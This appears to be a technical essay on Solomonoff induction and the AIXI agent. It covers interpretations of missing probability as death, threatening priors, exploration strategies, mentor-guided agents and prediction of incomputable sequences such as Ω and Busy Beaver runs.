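In each round, the agent AIXI chooses an action and receives a percept (an observation and a reward). If no percept arrives, the agent can't act again. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) therefore interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximises expected total reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. Death is then the worst outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, and the best if they range from −1 to 0. Adding the same number to all rewards normally makes no difference to an agent's choices, but here it can reverse them.

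Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. A safe action earns 1 per round. A risky action earns 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in round t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should play safe. We can extend the example by subtracting 2 from both rewards. Playing safe is then worth −1 and taking the risk is worth 0, so the agent should take the risk.

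Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could make an agent shut itself down once it was able to, but they add that a suicidal agent would pose its own dangers.

An agent that survives also becomes too confident that it is safe. Suppose the true environment kills it with probability 0.1 per round, and the agent initially gives equal weight to this environment and to a normalised version without the risk. Each round it survives multiplies the ratio of the dangerous environment's weight to the safe one's by 0.9, and only its death could raise that ratio. After 20 rounds, the dangerous environment's weight is down to about 11%, and the agent estimates its risk of dying in the next round at 1.1% instead of 10%.

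Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of dying, and there are reasons to expect that it won't. M assigns a probability of at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)) to a sequence being n ones and then stopping. This minimum is much higher for n = 2²⁰ than for most nearby numbers, even if nothing dangerous happens at that point. The data may also continue after the agent is destroyed. For example, a broken camera might keep sending 0s, which M can predict without any missing probability.

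### A failed predictor or a set of probabilities

We can also treat the hypotheses as predictors whose forecasts M combines, without assuming that any of them describes how the data arise. A program that stops writing has then just failed to make a forecast. This fits Sterkenburg's view that semimeasures are mainly a formal device, which Levin needed to get a class that a machine can list.

If the gap is only a defect, it makes sense to fill it, and normalising never increases the log-loss. But it is hard to justify one way of filling it over another. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical method, and certainly none that keeps the result lower semicomputable.

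They propose letting M represent the set of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as M does, without choosing among them. Each measure in the set distributes the missing probability after x among the infinite continuations of x. If we rescale the weights in the three-program example to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so that they sum to one, the probability of another 0 after a 0 can be anything from 0.8 to 1, and Solomonoff's normalisation gives 1.

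An agent with such a set needs a further rule for choosing actions. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule that ranks plans by their lowest expected value over the set, which they calculate with the Choquet integral. In their example, the worst case after the interaction breaks off is that the agent gets the lower reward in every later round. Always taking the risk is then worth 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3.

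| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe and risky plans, rewards 1 and 2 | Safe and risky plans, rewards −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with zero reward | 1 and 2/3 | −1 and 0 |
| Worst case in the set | 1 and 4/3 | −1 and −2/3 |
| Solomonoff normalisation | 1 and 2 | −1 and 0 |

Shifting the rewards reverses the agent's choice only under the death reading. Under the worst-case rule, subtracting 2 from every reward lowers the value of both plans by 2, so their order stays the same. If zero is the lowest possible reward, the worst case is a reward of zero from then on, and the rule gives the same values as the death reading.

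The worst-case rule also has a technical advantage. If utilities are continuous, lower semicomputable and never negative, the value of the best plan under this rule is lower semicomputable. Under the death reading, that value may not be lower semicomputable when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance about the missing probability doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a philosophically justified normalisation instead.

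For a predictor whose data come from a computable measure, all these treatments eventually agree, because the gap approaches zero. But an agent must also evaluate actions it never takes, and the gap may remain for those. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can either stay put or jump off a cliff. If rewards are non-negative, the agent never jumps, so it never learns from its data whether the jump is fatal or harmless.

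## The same assumption for an agent that acts

AIXI, like Solomonoff's predictor, relies on the assumption that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, but the assumption guarantees less for an agent. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it forecast, and each bit tests every hypothesis, whereas an agent's actions determine which parts of the environment it sees.

### Environments that respond to actions

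In round t, the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which includes a reward rₜ. A description of the environment must now cover every possible course of action, so an environment ν takes a sequence of actions as input and assigns a probability to each string of percepts, written ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

For any fixed sequence of actions, ν is a semimeasure over percepts, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts may sum to less than 1. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. ν must also be chronological, meaning that the probability of the percepts up to round t can't depend on actions after round t. For example, if opening a box reveals a coin with probability 1/2, this probability must be the same whether the agent later keeps the coin or gives it away.

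Such a ν is usually called a chronological conditional semimeasure. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, warn that, despite the name, ν is not a conditional probability, because it is not derived from a joint distribution over actions and percepts. It assigns no probabilities to actions. Only percepts can change the weights of the hypotheses, so choosing an action is not in itself evidence about the environment.

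Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and the environment as two machines, each of which reads the tape that the other writes. The hypothesis class contains all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. The mixture is the same weighted sum as before, with the actions added as an input:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = sum over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

### The AIXI rule

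Hutter starts with an agent that knows the true environment μ and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Replacing μ with ξ gives AIXI. If the agent's last round is m, its action in round t is:

aₜ = arg max over aₜ of Σ over eₜ, max over aₜ₊₁, Σ over eₜ₊₁, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The rule is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the mixture's probability for a sequence of percepts, given a sequence of actions. It includes past rounds, so hypotheses that fit them badly contribute little. Dividing it by the probability of the past percepts would turn it into a forecast, but that divisor is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The bracket is the total reward from now on. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts after an action, and each max picks the best action given everything seen by then. "Arg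 max" is the action with the highest total.

For example, suppose an agent has two rounds left. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. Opening a box gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns these two hypotheses equal weight. Playing safe twice gives a total of 1.2. If the agent opens the box first, it can react to the result. Half the time it gets 1 and opens the box again, for a total of 2, and half the time it gets 0 and then plays safe, for a total of 0.6. The average is 1.3, so the agent opens the box first.

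The order of the max and Σ operations matters. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, the best plan that included the box would be worth only 1.1, and the agent would choose the safe plan. Alternating between max and Σ accounts for the value of information, so AIXI explores without a separate instruction.

If there is no last round, the total reward can be infinite. The usual solution is to multiply the reward in round t by a discount factor γₜ, chosen so that the factors have a finite sum. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Its value is the expected discounted average of its future rewards, which lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses this shorter definition for any countable class of environments with positive weights.

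### Dominance for every sequence of actions

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes the step from predictor to agent as replacing computable sequences with computable environments. Hutter writes that AIXI's only assumption about the environment is that it is sampled from a computable distribution. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), the assumption that the true environment belongs to the class of environments considered is rather weak, because the class is so large.

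Under this assumption, dominance holds separately for each sequence of actions, because μ is still one of the non-negative terms in the sum:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w(μ) × μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

The inequality also holds when the agent chooses its actions in response to what it sees. To get the probability of a whole history, we multiply μ's probability for the percepts by the policy's probabilities for the actions. We multiply ξ by the same action probabilities, so the inequality holds with the same constant. The proof for passive prediction then applies to the percepts, so whatever the agent does, the mixture's log-loss on them exceeds μ's by at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits.

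A similar bound holds for an agent with a smaller class of models. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) shows that, for any model ρ in the class, the prediction error along a given sequence of actions is at most −ln w(ρ) + D(μ‖ρ), where D(μ‖ρ) is how much ρ's expected log-loss exceeds that of the true environment μ. If ρ has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and its total expected log-loss is 5 nats more than μ's, the bound is about 74 nats. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) shows that the agent's value estimates also converge if some model in the class approximates the environment well.

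*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that if the class of environments contains the true environment μ, the mixture's estimate of a policy's value converges to the true value with probability one while the agent follows that policy. AIXI therefore learns how much reward to expect from its own behaviour, but the theorem doesn't cover policies AIXI isn't following.

### Actions never tried

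Suppose the agent with the box cares only about the next reward. Its expected reward is 0.6 for playing safe and 0.5 for opening the box, so it plays safe in every round. Both hypotheses correctly predict the reward for the safe action, so the agent's forecasts are perfect from the start and the hypotheses' weights stay at 1/2 forever. If the box in fact always gives a reward of 1, the agent gets 0.4 less per round than it could, even though the true environment has half of the total weight.

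An agent that looks further ahead would open this box. Laurent Orseau proved that looking ahead isn't enough in general, and Leike gives a version of the proof. In a deterministic environment μ, staying put could earn 1/2 per round, while exploring earns nothing for a stretch so long that the agent cares little about any reward that comes after it.

If AIXI explored infinitely often in μ, the true value of its policy would be close to zero each time it set out. Its estimate of that value would also have to approach zero, because its estimates converge to the true values. But μ is deterministic and fits all the data, so its weight never falls below w(μ), and in μ staying put is worth 1/2. AIXI's estimate for the best plan is therefore always at least w(μ)/2, which is a contradiction. So AIXI stops exploring after some round.

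A second computable environment can be identical to μ up to that round and afterwards give a reward of 1 per round to an agent that explores. AIXI behaves there exactly as it did in μ, so it never discovers the change and from then on gets half the reward it could. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", and it occurs for every choice of positive weights on a class that includes all computable environments.

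### A prior that threatens disaster

Leike and Hutter show that some choices of weights can prevent exploration from the first round onward. They take any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing, and build an environment ν around it. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as the ordinary mixture ξ. After the first departure from π, the reward is 0 forever. This ν belongs to the hypothesis class because ξ is lower semicomputable and π is computable.

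The new mixture gives most of its weight to the threat:

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is a small positive number. If ε = 0.01, then ξ′ = 0.5ν + 0.005ξ. Every environment in the class keeps at least 0.005 times its old weight, so the true environment still has positive weight and ξ′ still dominates the whole class.

ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights in the ratio 100 to 1. The threat's posterior weight is 1/1.01, or about 99%, after any number of rounds. Suppose the value of following π under ξ is currently 0.3. The agent then compares its options as follows.

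| Next action | Value under the threat ν (weight 0.9901) | Value under ξ (weight 0.0099) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow π | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Depart from π | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.0099 |

The agent follows π as long as ξ gives π a value above ε. Departing from π might bring a reward of 1 in every round, but the agent could only learn this by departing.

The agent's predictions are as good as before, because along π, ξ′ equals 0.505 × ξ for every string of percepts, and the constant cancels out of the forecasts. On other sequences of actions, the log-loss of ξ′ exceeds that of ξ by at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. This extra loss is small and fixed for a predictor, but the same change of prior can alter every action an agent takes.

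AIXI may abandon π if π's expected value falls below ε, since AIXI then has little to lose. But Leike and Hutter can choose ε small enough to prevent this for any given number of rounds. There are finitely many histories of that length, and ξ gives π a positive value after each, so some ε is smaller than all these values. With discounting, the later rounds hardly matter, so they can bring AIXI's value as close as they like to that of π in every environment.

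The problem also arises when an agent is rewarded for predicting. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correct guess of the next bit, and π guesses only every third bit correctly. An agent trapped into following π earns 1/3 per round on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. According to Leike and Hutter, AIXI succeeds at this task if it maximizes only the next reward. This is probably because, when it has learned that π's next guess will be wrong, following π would earn nothing in that round.

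The construction doesn't depend on ξ being in its own class. Leike's later version pairs each environment with a second environment that behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives zero reward after any departure from π. Moving most of each environment's weight to its pair has the same effect.

Another prior from the 2015 paper makes an agent with a fixed lifetime of m rounds indifferent between all actions. Suppose there are two buttons, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The universal machine first reads an extra input bit for each round and swaps the buttons in the rounds where the bit is 1. The bits are independent fair coin flips, so both buttons have an expected reward of 1/2 in every round, and nothing the agent learns in one round helps it in the next.

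### What happens to the claims of optimality

Hutter wrote in 2003 that there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Shane Legg and Hutter later defined an agent's intelligence as its average value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI with the same prior by definition has the highest possible score, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still presents it as the upper bound of this measure.

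The score depends heavily on the prior. A threatening prior can make AIXI imitate almost any computable policy, including a terrible one. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with such a prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is calculated with a different universal prior. Every computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some universal prior.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, but every policy has this property. If another policy first differs from a given policy after some history, there is an environment that reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the given policy's action and 0 forever for the other's. This environment is computable because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

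Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of prior. One could object that the threatening prior is contrived, because it favours the threat over an environment that gives reward 1 forever after any departure from π, even though the two have programs of almost the same length. We might require the universal machine to be natural, for example by allowing only machines that can simulate a reference machine, and be simulated by it, using few extra bits. But we would then have to choose the reference machine, and the requirement might not exclude much, since describing the threatening machine takes roughly the extra bits needed to describe π and ε, and doing nothing is a very simple policy. The objection also doesn't apply to Orseau's result, which doesn't need a contrived prior.

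### Adding exploration

A smaller hypothesis class can give a stronger guarantee. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the current state and action, and the agent eventually returns to every state whatever it does, so no disaster is permanent. Hutter proved that if an agent mixes only over these environments, with finitely many states, and plans further and further ahead over time, its value converges to the best possible. AIXI's assumption is weaker because its class is much larger, but that class also includes environments with threats that can trap the agent.

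To keep the large class of environments, researchers have changed how the agent explores. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp calculates how much information it could expect to gain by exploring. It explores for a long stretch if this exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, and otherwise acts like AIXI. If its planning horizon doesn't grow too fast, the time-averaged gap between its value and the best possible value approaches zero in every environment in the class.

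Thompson sampling instead samples an environment from the posterior, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then samples again. Leike proves that the expected gap between its value and the best possible value approaches zero. With ε = 0.01, an agent facing the threatening prior would sample an ordinary hypothesis about one time in a hundred. If the best policy under that hypothesis departs from π, the agent departs from π too, and a single reward above zero refutes the threat.

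But the threat is sometimes real, as when one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 forever, the other leads to 0 forever, and the agent has no clue which is which. No policy does well in both versions of this environment. The guarantees for BayesExp and Thompson sampling still hold, because they compare the agent with the best it can do from its current position, and an agent in an inescapable trap is doing as well as it can. Leike and Hutter also object that BayesExp must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike shows that Thompson sampling's average loss per round, compared with following the best policy from the start, approaches zero if the environment always allows enough recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets mild conditions.

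### Theorems that state the assumption

Some later agents leave exploration to a mentor. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, design an agent that sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode. The probability that it does so is proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a maximum of one. Their first assumption is that the true environment is in the class of world-models and the mentor's policy is in a class of policies. Both have positive prior weight.

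Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. The agent's predictions become accurate for the mentor's policy and its own, but this isn't guaranteed for other policies. A mentor who departs from π without disaster would refute a threat like ν, but if the mentor never departs from π, the agent may not either. They admit that the assumption requires huge classes, which make the agent extremely impractical to compute.

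Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, likewise assume that the environment belongs to a countable class. They call this assumption innocuous if the class contains all semicomputable stochastic world-models. Their agent keeps the world-models with the highest posterior weights, taking enough to cover, say, 95% of the total. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. When a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent asks the mentor for an action. In the long run, the agent's value is at least the mentor's, and its requests for help become rare.

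The proof requires a true hypothesis with positive weight, a condition commonly called a "grain of truth" (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*). Every other hypothesis then either loses all its weight or comes to agree with the true one about the future under the actions the agent takes. The models in the top 95% must therefore eventually agree with the true one, so the agent's worst-case estimate of its own value becomes accurate. The condition is harder to satisfy when the environment contains other agents of the same kind.

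## How prediction fares when the world is not computable

As with the agent that had a smaller class of models, a mixture can predict well even if none of its hypotheses is true. Suppose the data come from an environment μ that may be outside the class, and let ν be any hypothesis in the class. If x is the string of the first n symbols, then:

E[ln(μ(x)/ξ(x))] ≤ ln(1/w(ν)) + E[ln(μ(x)/ν(x))]

Here E is the average over the strings that μ produces. The left side is how much the mixture's expected log-loss exceeds that of predicting with μ itself, and the last term is the same excess for ν. If ν is the true environment, the last term is zero and the inequality reduces to the earlier bound. If no hypothesis is true, the mixture still does at most ln(1/w(ν)) nats worse than any hypothesis ν, so its success depends on how closely some hypothesis approximates the world.

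The three coins from the start are poor approximations of the fourth coin, which lands heads one time in ten. The best of them is the fair coin, whose log-loss exceeds the true coin's by 0.53 bits per toss on average. Its weight of 1/2 adds one bit, so the bound for 1,000 tosses is 532 bits, and it grows by about 0.53 bits with each further toss.

M has far more hypotheses. Hutter points out that M predicts μ well if the expected excess of even one computable predictor grows more slowly than n. The average excess per symbol then approaches zero. So does the average squared error of M's forecasts, because the expected excess in each round is at least twice the squared error. M can still make occasional bad forecasts.

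### A bound for every sequence

The inequality follows from the limit that dominance sets on the mixture's log-loss for every string x:

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + log₂(1/w(ν))

If we average this over the strings that μ produces and subtract μ's log-loss, we get the first inequality. Sterkenburg treats the second as an optimality theorem because it holds on every sequence and requires no assumption about the world.

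The fixed number of bits, log₂(1/w(ν)), can be large. Suppose a program contains the results of 1,000 evenly matched games that have not been played yet. Its log-loss on those results is zero, while M's is about 1,000 bits. The bound allows this because a program that long has a weight of only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a sharper bound for a version of Solomonoff induction that can use background information. A predictor can beat this version by at most the algorithmic mutual information between the predictor and the data, which is the information about the data built into the predictor in advance. The mutual information is roughly the number of bits that having the data would save in writing the predictor's program. If the 1,000 stored results are unrelated to the real ones, the program is just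 as long, but the mutual information is close to zero.

Two predictors can have similar total log-loss and still make different forecasts in some rounds. On Hutter and Muchnik's sequence α, their mixture's forecasts don't converge to 1/2, but its total log-loss stays within a fixed number of bits of the fair coin's because its gains in some rounds offset its losses in others.

### A coin with an incomputable bias

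Only countably many numbers are computable, so if a coin's chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it is incomputable with probability one. No hypothesis in M's class then assigns heads exactly the right probability on every toss. But the class does contain Laplace's rule, whose expected log-loss over n tosses exceeds that of the true probabilities by only about ½ log₂ n bits.

After n tosses, we can estimate the bias to within about 1/√n, so the data can distinguish roughly √n different biases. Picking out one of them takes log₂ √n = ½ log₂ n bits. For a million tosses, that is about 1,000 biases and 10 bits. Whether the exact bias is computable makes no difference, because we can't determine its later digits from the data.

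With a 100-bit header for Laplace's rule, M's expected excess after a million tosses is at most about 110 bits, or 76 nats. The average squared error is then at most 0.000038, so a typical forecast is off by about 0.006. If the bias is close to 1/3, then over three million tosses the best strategy is wrong a million times on average, and M is wrong at most about 1,025,000 times. For a computable bias with a 100-bit description, the limit was 1,024,000.

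A loaded die has five free parameters, because its six probabilities must sum to one, so a million rolls cost about 50 bits.

M's individual forecasts also converge for almost every bias. Suppose the bias is drawn uniformly at random before the coin is tossed. Laplace's rule then gives the probabilities for the whole process, and these are computable. With probability one, M's forecasts therefore approach those of Laplace's rule, which approach the true bias. The argument may fail for some biases, but the chance of drawing one of them is zero. Leike also notes that Solomonoff induction may converge on some incomputable measures.

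Hutter claimed more broadly in 2007 that Solomonoff's model, M, "even performs well (actually better) in non-computable environments". He was comparing it with statistical predictors such as Laplace's rule. Any computable mixture over a family of models is a hypothesis in M's class, so M is never more than a fixed number of bits worse than the mixture, whether or not the true parameters are computable. If they are computable, the mixture's excess loss usually keeps growing with log n while M's stays bounded. Hutter is right that M matches or beats these predictors. But this makes M a good predictor only if at least one of them is good, and in some worlds every computable predictor predicts badly.

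The ten-bit excess does not depend on the data coming from a coin. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) compares a predictor with the best hypothesis in a class when the data may come from a larger set of sources. If the data can be any sequence, Yuri Shtarkov's predictor has the smallest worst-case excess loss. It gives each sequence a probability proportional to the highest probability that any hypothesis in the class gives it. For the class of all coins and a million bits, its log-loss is about 10.3 bits above that of the best-fitting coin, whatever the sequence.

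### The list of halting programs

Suppose all programs are numbered, and bit i of a sequence is 1 if program i eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. The universal prior M predicts this sequence very well, even though no program can print it, since such a program would solve the halting problem.

To find the first n bits, we only need to know how many of the first n programs halt. Suppose five of the first eight do. We can run all eight in parallel until five have halted, and then we know the other three never will. The number of halting programs is at most n, so it takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, quote this result as part of a 1968 lemma by J. Barzdins. The result applies to any set whose members a program can list.

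The lemma assumes that n is known, but in prediction the length of the data isn't known in advance. We can solve this by rounding n up to a power of two, 2ᵏ. The program then contains a header that writes each binary digit of k twice and ends with 01, followed by k + 1 bits for the number of halting programs among the first 2ᵏ. It also contains a fixed number c of bits for the instructions. M's total log-loss on the bits the program writes is at most the program's total length.

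| Programs on the list | k | Header for k | Number that halt | M's total log-loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 bits | 11 bits | 21 + c bits |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 12 bits | 21 bits | 33 + c bits |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 12 bits | 31 bits | 43 + c bits |

In the first million bits, M can therefore give the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 33 + c times.

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one query per hour. If scientists tested a box for a century by asking about programs in numerical order, they would get about 877,000 answers. No program can print all the answers the box would ever give, but M would assign the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most 33 + c times among these 877,000.

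M's total log-loss on this sequence grows without limit. Schubert (1977) proves in *Predictability and Randomness* that it stays bounded only on computable sequences. Suppose M gave every beginning of a sequence a probability above 2⁻¹⁰. Fewer than 1,024 infinite sequences can have this property. A program could store enough of the beginning to distinguish our sequence from the others, then find each further bit by waiting until its estimate of M's probability for some continuation rises above 2⁻¹⁰. The sequence would therefore be computable.

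Computable predictors can do far worse than M here. Barzdins also found a set whose members a program can list, but whose first n bits are hard to reconstruct quickly from a short description. For any computable limit on running time, every description that reconstructs these bits within the limit needs at least some fixed fraction of n bits. A computable predictor with a low log-loss would provide a shorter description, because we could encode the data using its forecasts. Every computable predictor's log-loss on this set must therefore grow in proportion to n, while M's grows roughly like log n. M does better because its definition counts everything that programs write, however long they take.

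### The digits of Ω

The binary digits of Ω, the halting probability, contain the same information in a much denser form. The first 20 digits determine which of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 bits are programs that halt. M's loss on these 20 bits can be spread over two million predictions when it predicts the list of halting programs, but over only 20 when it predicts Ω itself.

Chaitin showed that the digits can't be compressed. From the first n digits, a program can find everything that programs of up to n bits print, and then print the first number missing from that list. No program of n bits or fewer prints this number. Adding a fixed number c of bits to any program for the n digits gives a program that does print it, so every program for the n digits must be longer than n − c bits.

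M therefore can't do much better than a fair coin at predicting the digits of Ω. A program can list strings to which M gives more than 2ᵏ times the coin's probability, choosing them so that none begins with another. M's probabilities for these strings sum to at most one, so the coin's sum to less than 2⁻ᵏ. By the Kraft–Chaitin theorem, each string then has a codeword about k bits shorter than the string itself, apart from a few bits to state k. For large k, no beginning of Ω can be among these strings, because its digits have no such short description.

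This makes the digits of Ω Martin-Löf random, by a theorem that Schubert proves and credits to Levin. M's total log-loss after a million digits is a million bits, give or take a constant. Computable predictors can't do much better. For example, a program that stores the first 1,000 digits reduces its loss by 1,000 bits, but predicts later digits no better than chance.

Someone who knows Ω has zero log-loss, so by comparison M fails completely. In the first inequality, the fair coin is about the best approximation available, and its log-loss exceeds that of the true distribution by one bit per digit.

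Adding noise makes the failure milder. Suppose that each toss uses a coin with a 60% chance of heads if the next digit of Ω is 1, and a 40% chance if it is 0. Someone who doesn't know Ω can't distinguish the tosses from those of a fair coin. Someone who knows Ω has a log-loss of 0.971 bits per toss, while M's is about 1 bit. The difference of about 0.029 bits per toss adds up to about 29,000 bits in a million tosses. If a computable rule governs only some of the bits and the others come from Ω, M faces the separate problem of learning the rule among bits it can't predict.

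### A sequence that contradicts every guess

Some sequences are worse for M than the digits of Ω. Someone with enough computing power could calculate M's normalised forecast in each round and make the next bit the opposite of M's best guess, so that M's best guess would be wrong every time. This sequence can't be computable, because M learns to predict every computable sequence.

*Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) compares M with the rule "always guess 0" on bits chosen by a being with a hypercomputer, a device that can do what no Turing machine can. The rule is right whenever the bit is 0, while M is never right. Tor Lattimore makes the same point about all predictors that don't use randomness, in the discussion of *Hutter's decision-theoretic argument for Solomonoff induction* (Ebtekar, 2022). Such a predictor can be wrong in all T rounds, while at least one of the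 rules "always 0" and "always 1" is wrong in at most T/2 of them.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Dai that the number of incorrect guesses was the wrong measure. He expected M's probabilities to approach 50%, so that M would lose by only a finite amount to a predictor that treated the bits as coin flips.

This follows from dominance. M's normalised forecast for the bit that arrives is always at most 1/2, so its log-loss in each round is at least the fair coin's 1 bit. But its total loss can exceed the coin's by at most log₂(1/w), where w is the coin's weight. If w = 2⁻²⁰, the limit is 20 bits over the whole infinite sequence. Each forecast below 0.4 for the correct bit adds at least 0.32 bits to the excess, so there can be at most 62 of them, and at most 686 below 0.49. Unlike on the sequence α, M never does better than the coin in a round, so it has no earlier gains to offset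 later losses, and its forecasts must converge to 1/2.

M can also avoid most of the wrong guesses by choosing at random. If it guesses each bit with the probability it assigns to that bit, the expected number of wrong guesses in a million rounds is at most about 500,007. The opponent can calculate M's forecasts but can't foresee its random choices. In the discussion with Ebtekar, Hutter similarly advised that losses other than log-loss require combining the predictors differently, and that some kinds of decision require randomisation.

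I think log-loss is the right measure of what M has learned here, because a forecast of 0.4999 for the correct bit is hardly a mistake. But someone who must act on M's best guess and gets no credit for being nearly right still loses every time.

### Dai's Busy Beaver numbers

Dai had raised a different objection in 2008, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Complexity and Intelligence*. It uses the Busy Beaver numbers, where BB(k) is the longest running time of any program of at most k bits that eventually halts. (The usual definition counts a machine's states instead of a program's bits.) BB(k) grows faster than any computable function. If a program could calculate an upper limit on BB(k), we could run every k-bit program for that long and conclude that those still running never halt.

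Dai's sequence consists of BB(1) 1s and a 0, then BB(2) 1s and a 0, and so on. Dai argued that during these enormous runs of 1s, the probability M assigns to ever seeing another 0 would get arbitrarily close to zero. A human mathematician who suspected the pattern would stay confident that another 0 was coming, so a human, who is presumably computable, would predict better than M.

Yudkowsky suggested repeatedly asking the mathematician for the probability that the next bit is 0. If a program can reproduce the answers, they form a computable predictor, and M's log-loss exceeds that predictor's by at most a constant. Yudkowsky thought that the mathematician's confidence might not fit any consistent set of next-bit probabilities. If such probabilities are computable and imply that another 0 is certain to come, a program can use them to calculate a deadline by which the 0 will have arrived with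 probability 99.9%. The Busy Beaver numbers keep exceeding such deadlines. No computable measure expresses the belief "a 0 will come, but later than any date I can calculate", though that belief is reasonable for this sequence.

Yudkowsky also doubted that M would stop expecting another 0, and a short calculation using the definition of BB(k) above supports him. Consider a machine that reads its coin flips as the digits of Ω. If the first k digits are correct, the machine can use them to determine which programs of up to k bits halt, calculate BB(k), and write the next run. Coin flips produce the first k digits of Ω with probability 2⁻ᵏ. M's total log-loss on the first k runs is therefore at most k + c bits, or about one bit per run, even though the runs soon become too long to write down.

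During a run of 0s, the probability M gives to another 0 is always at least the probability it gave, when the run began, to the run's exact length. If the probability of that length was below 1/1000, M's log loss on the run is at least about ten bits. That can happen in at most about a tenth of the runs, so M's probability of another 0 can't approach zero. The guarantee is weaker if we count states, because each new state adds more than one bit of information.

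In the 2009 discussion, Dai agreed that a computable human couldn't beat M in a pure prediction game, but moved from predictions to bets. A person can believe that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100) without being able to calculate this number. If a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101), the person can still see that the bet is worth taking. A reasoner can therefore use an incomputable probability by proving facts about it.

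Dai turned this into a game with runs of length BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 always pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A human who knows the rule should bet on 1 in every round after the first few, since the next 0 is too far away to be worth waiting for. M gives a 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ at places with a short description, such as when the current run is twice as long as the last one. An agent that follows M bets on 0 there and forgoes the 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This happens in every run, so its total loss compared with the human grows without limit.

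Yudkowsky had asked for an example without a superintelligent adversary, and this is one. He did not answer it in the thread. Dai's game shows that a bound on log-loss on every sequence doesn't give a similar bound on money lost. But the agent needs 2¹⁰⁰ mistaken bets to lose a single unit, and the human wins vastly more in the same time.

### Posterior weights when every hypothesis is false

Bayes' rule still shifts the weights when no hypothesis is true. The ratio of two weights depends only on their starting values and on the hypotheses' log-losses. If one hypothesis's total log-loss is 10 bits higher than another's, its weight relative to the other has fallen by a factor of 1,024.

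If one hypothesis has a lower average log-loss than all the others by a fixed margin, its weight approaches one. Another hypothesis may still give probabilities that are numerically closer to the true ones. Suppose that a coin lands heads one time in ten, and the only candidates are a fair coin and a coin that never lands heads. The fair coin's chance of heads is off by 0.4, and the other candidate's is off by 0.1. But the first head reduces the other candidate's weight to zero, so the fair coin gets all the weight.

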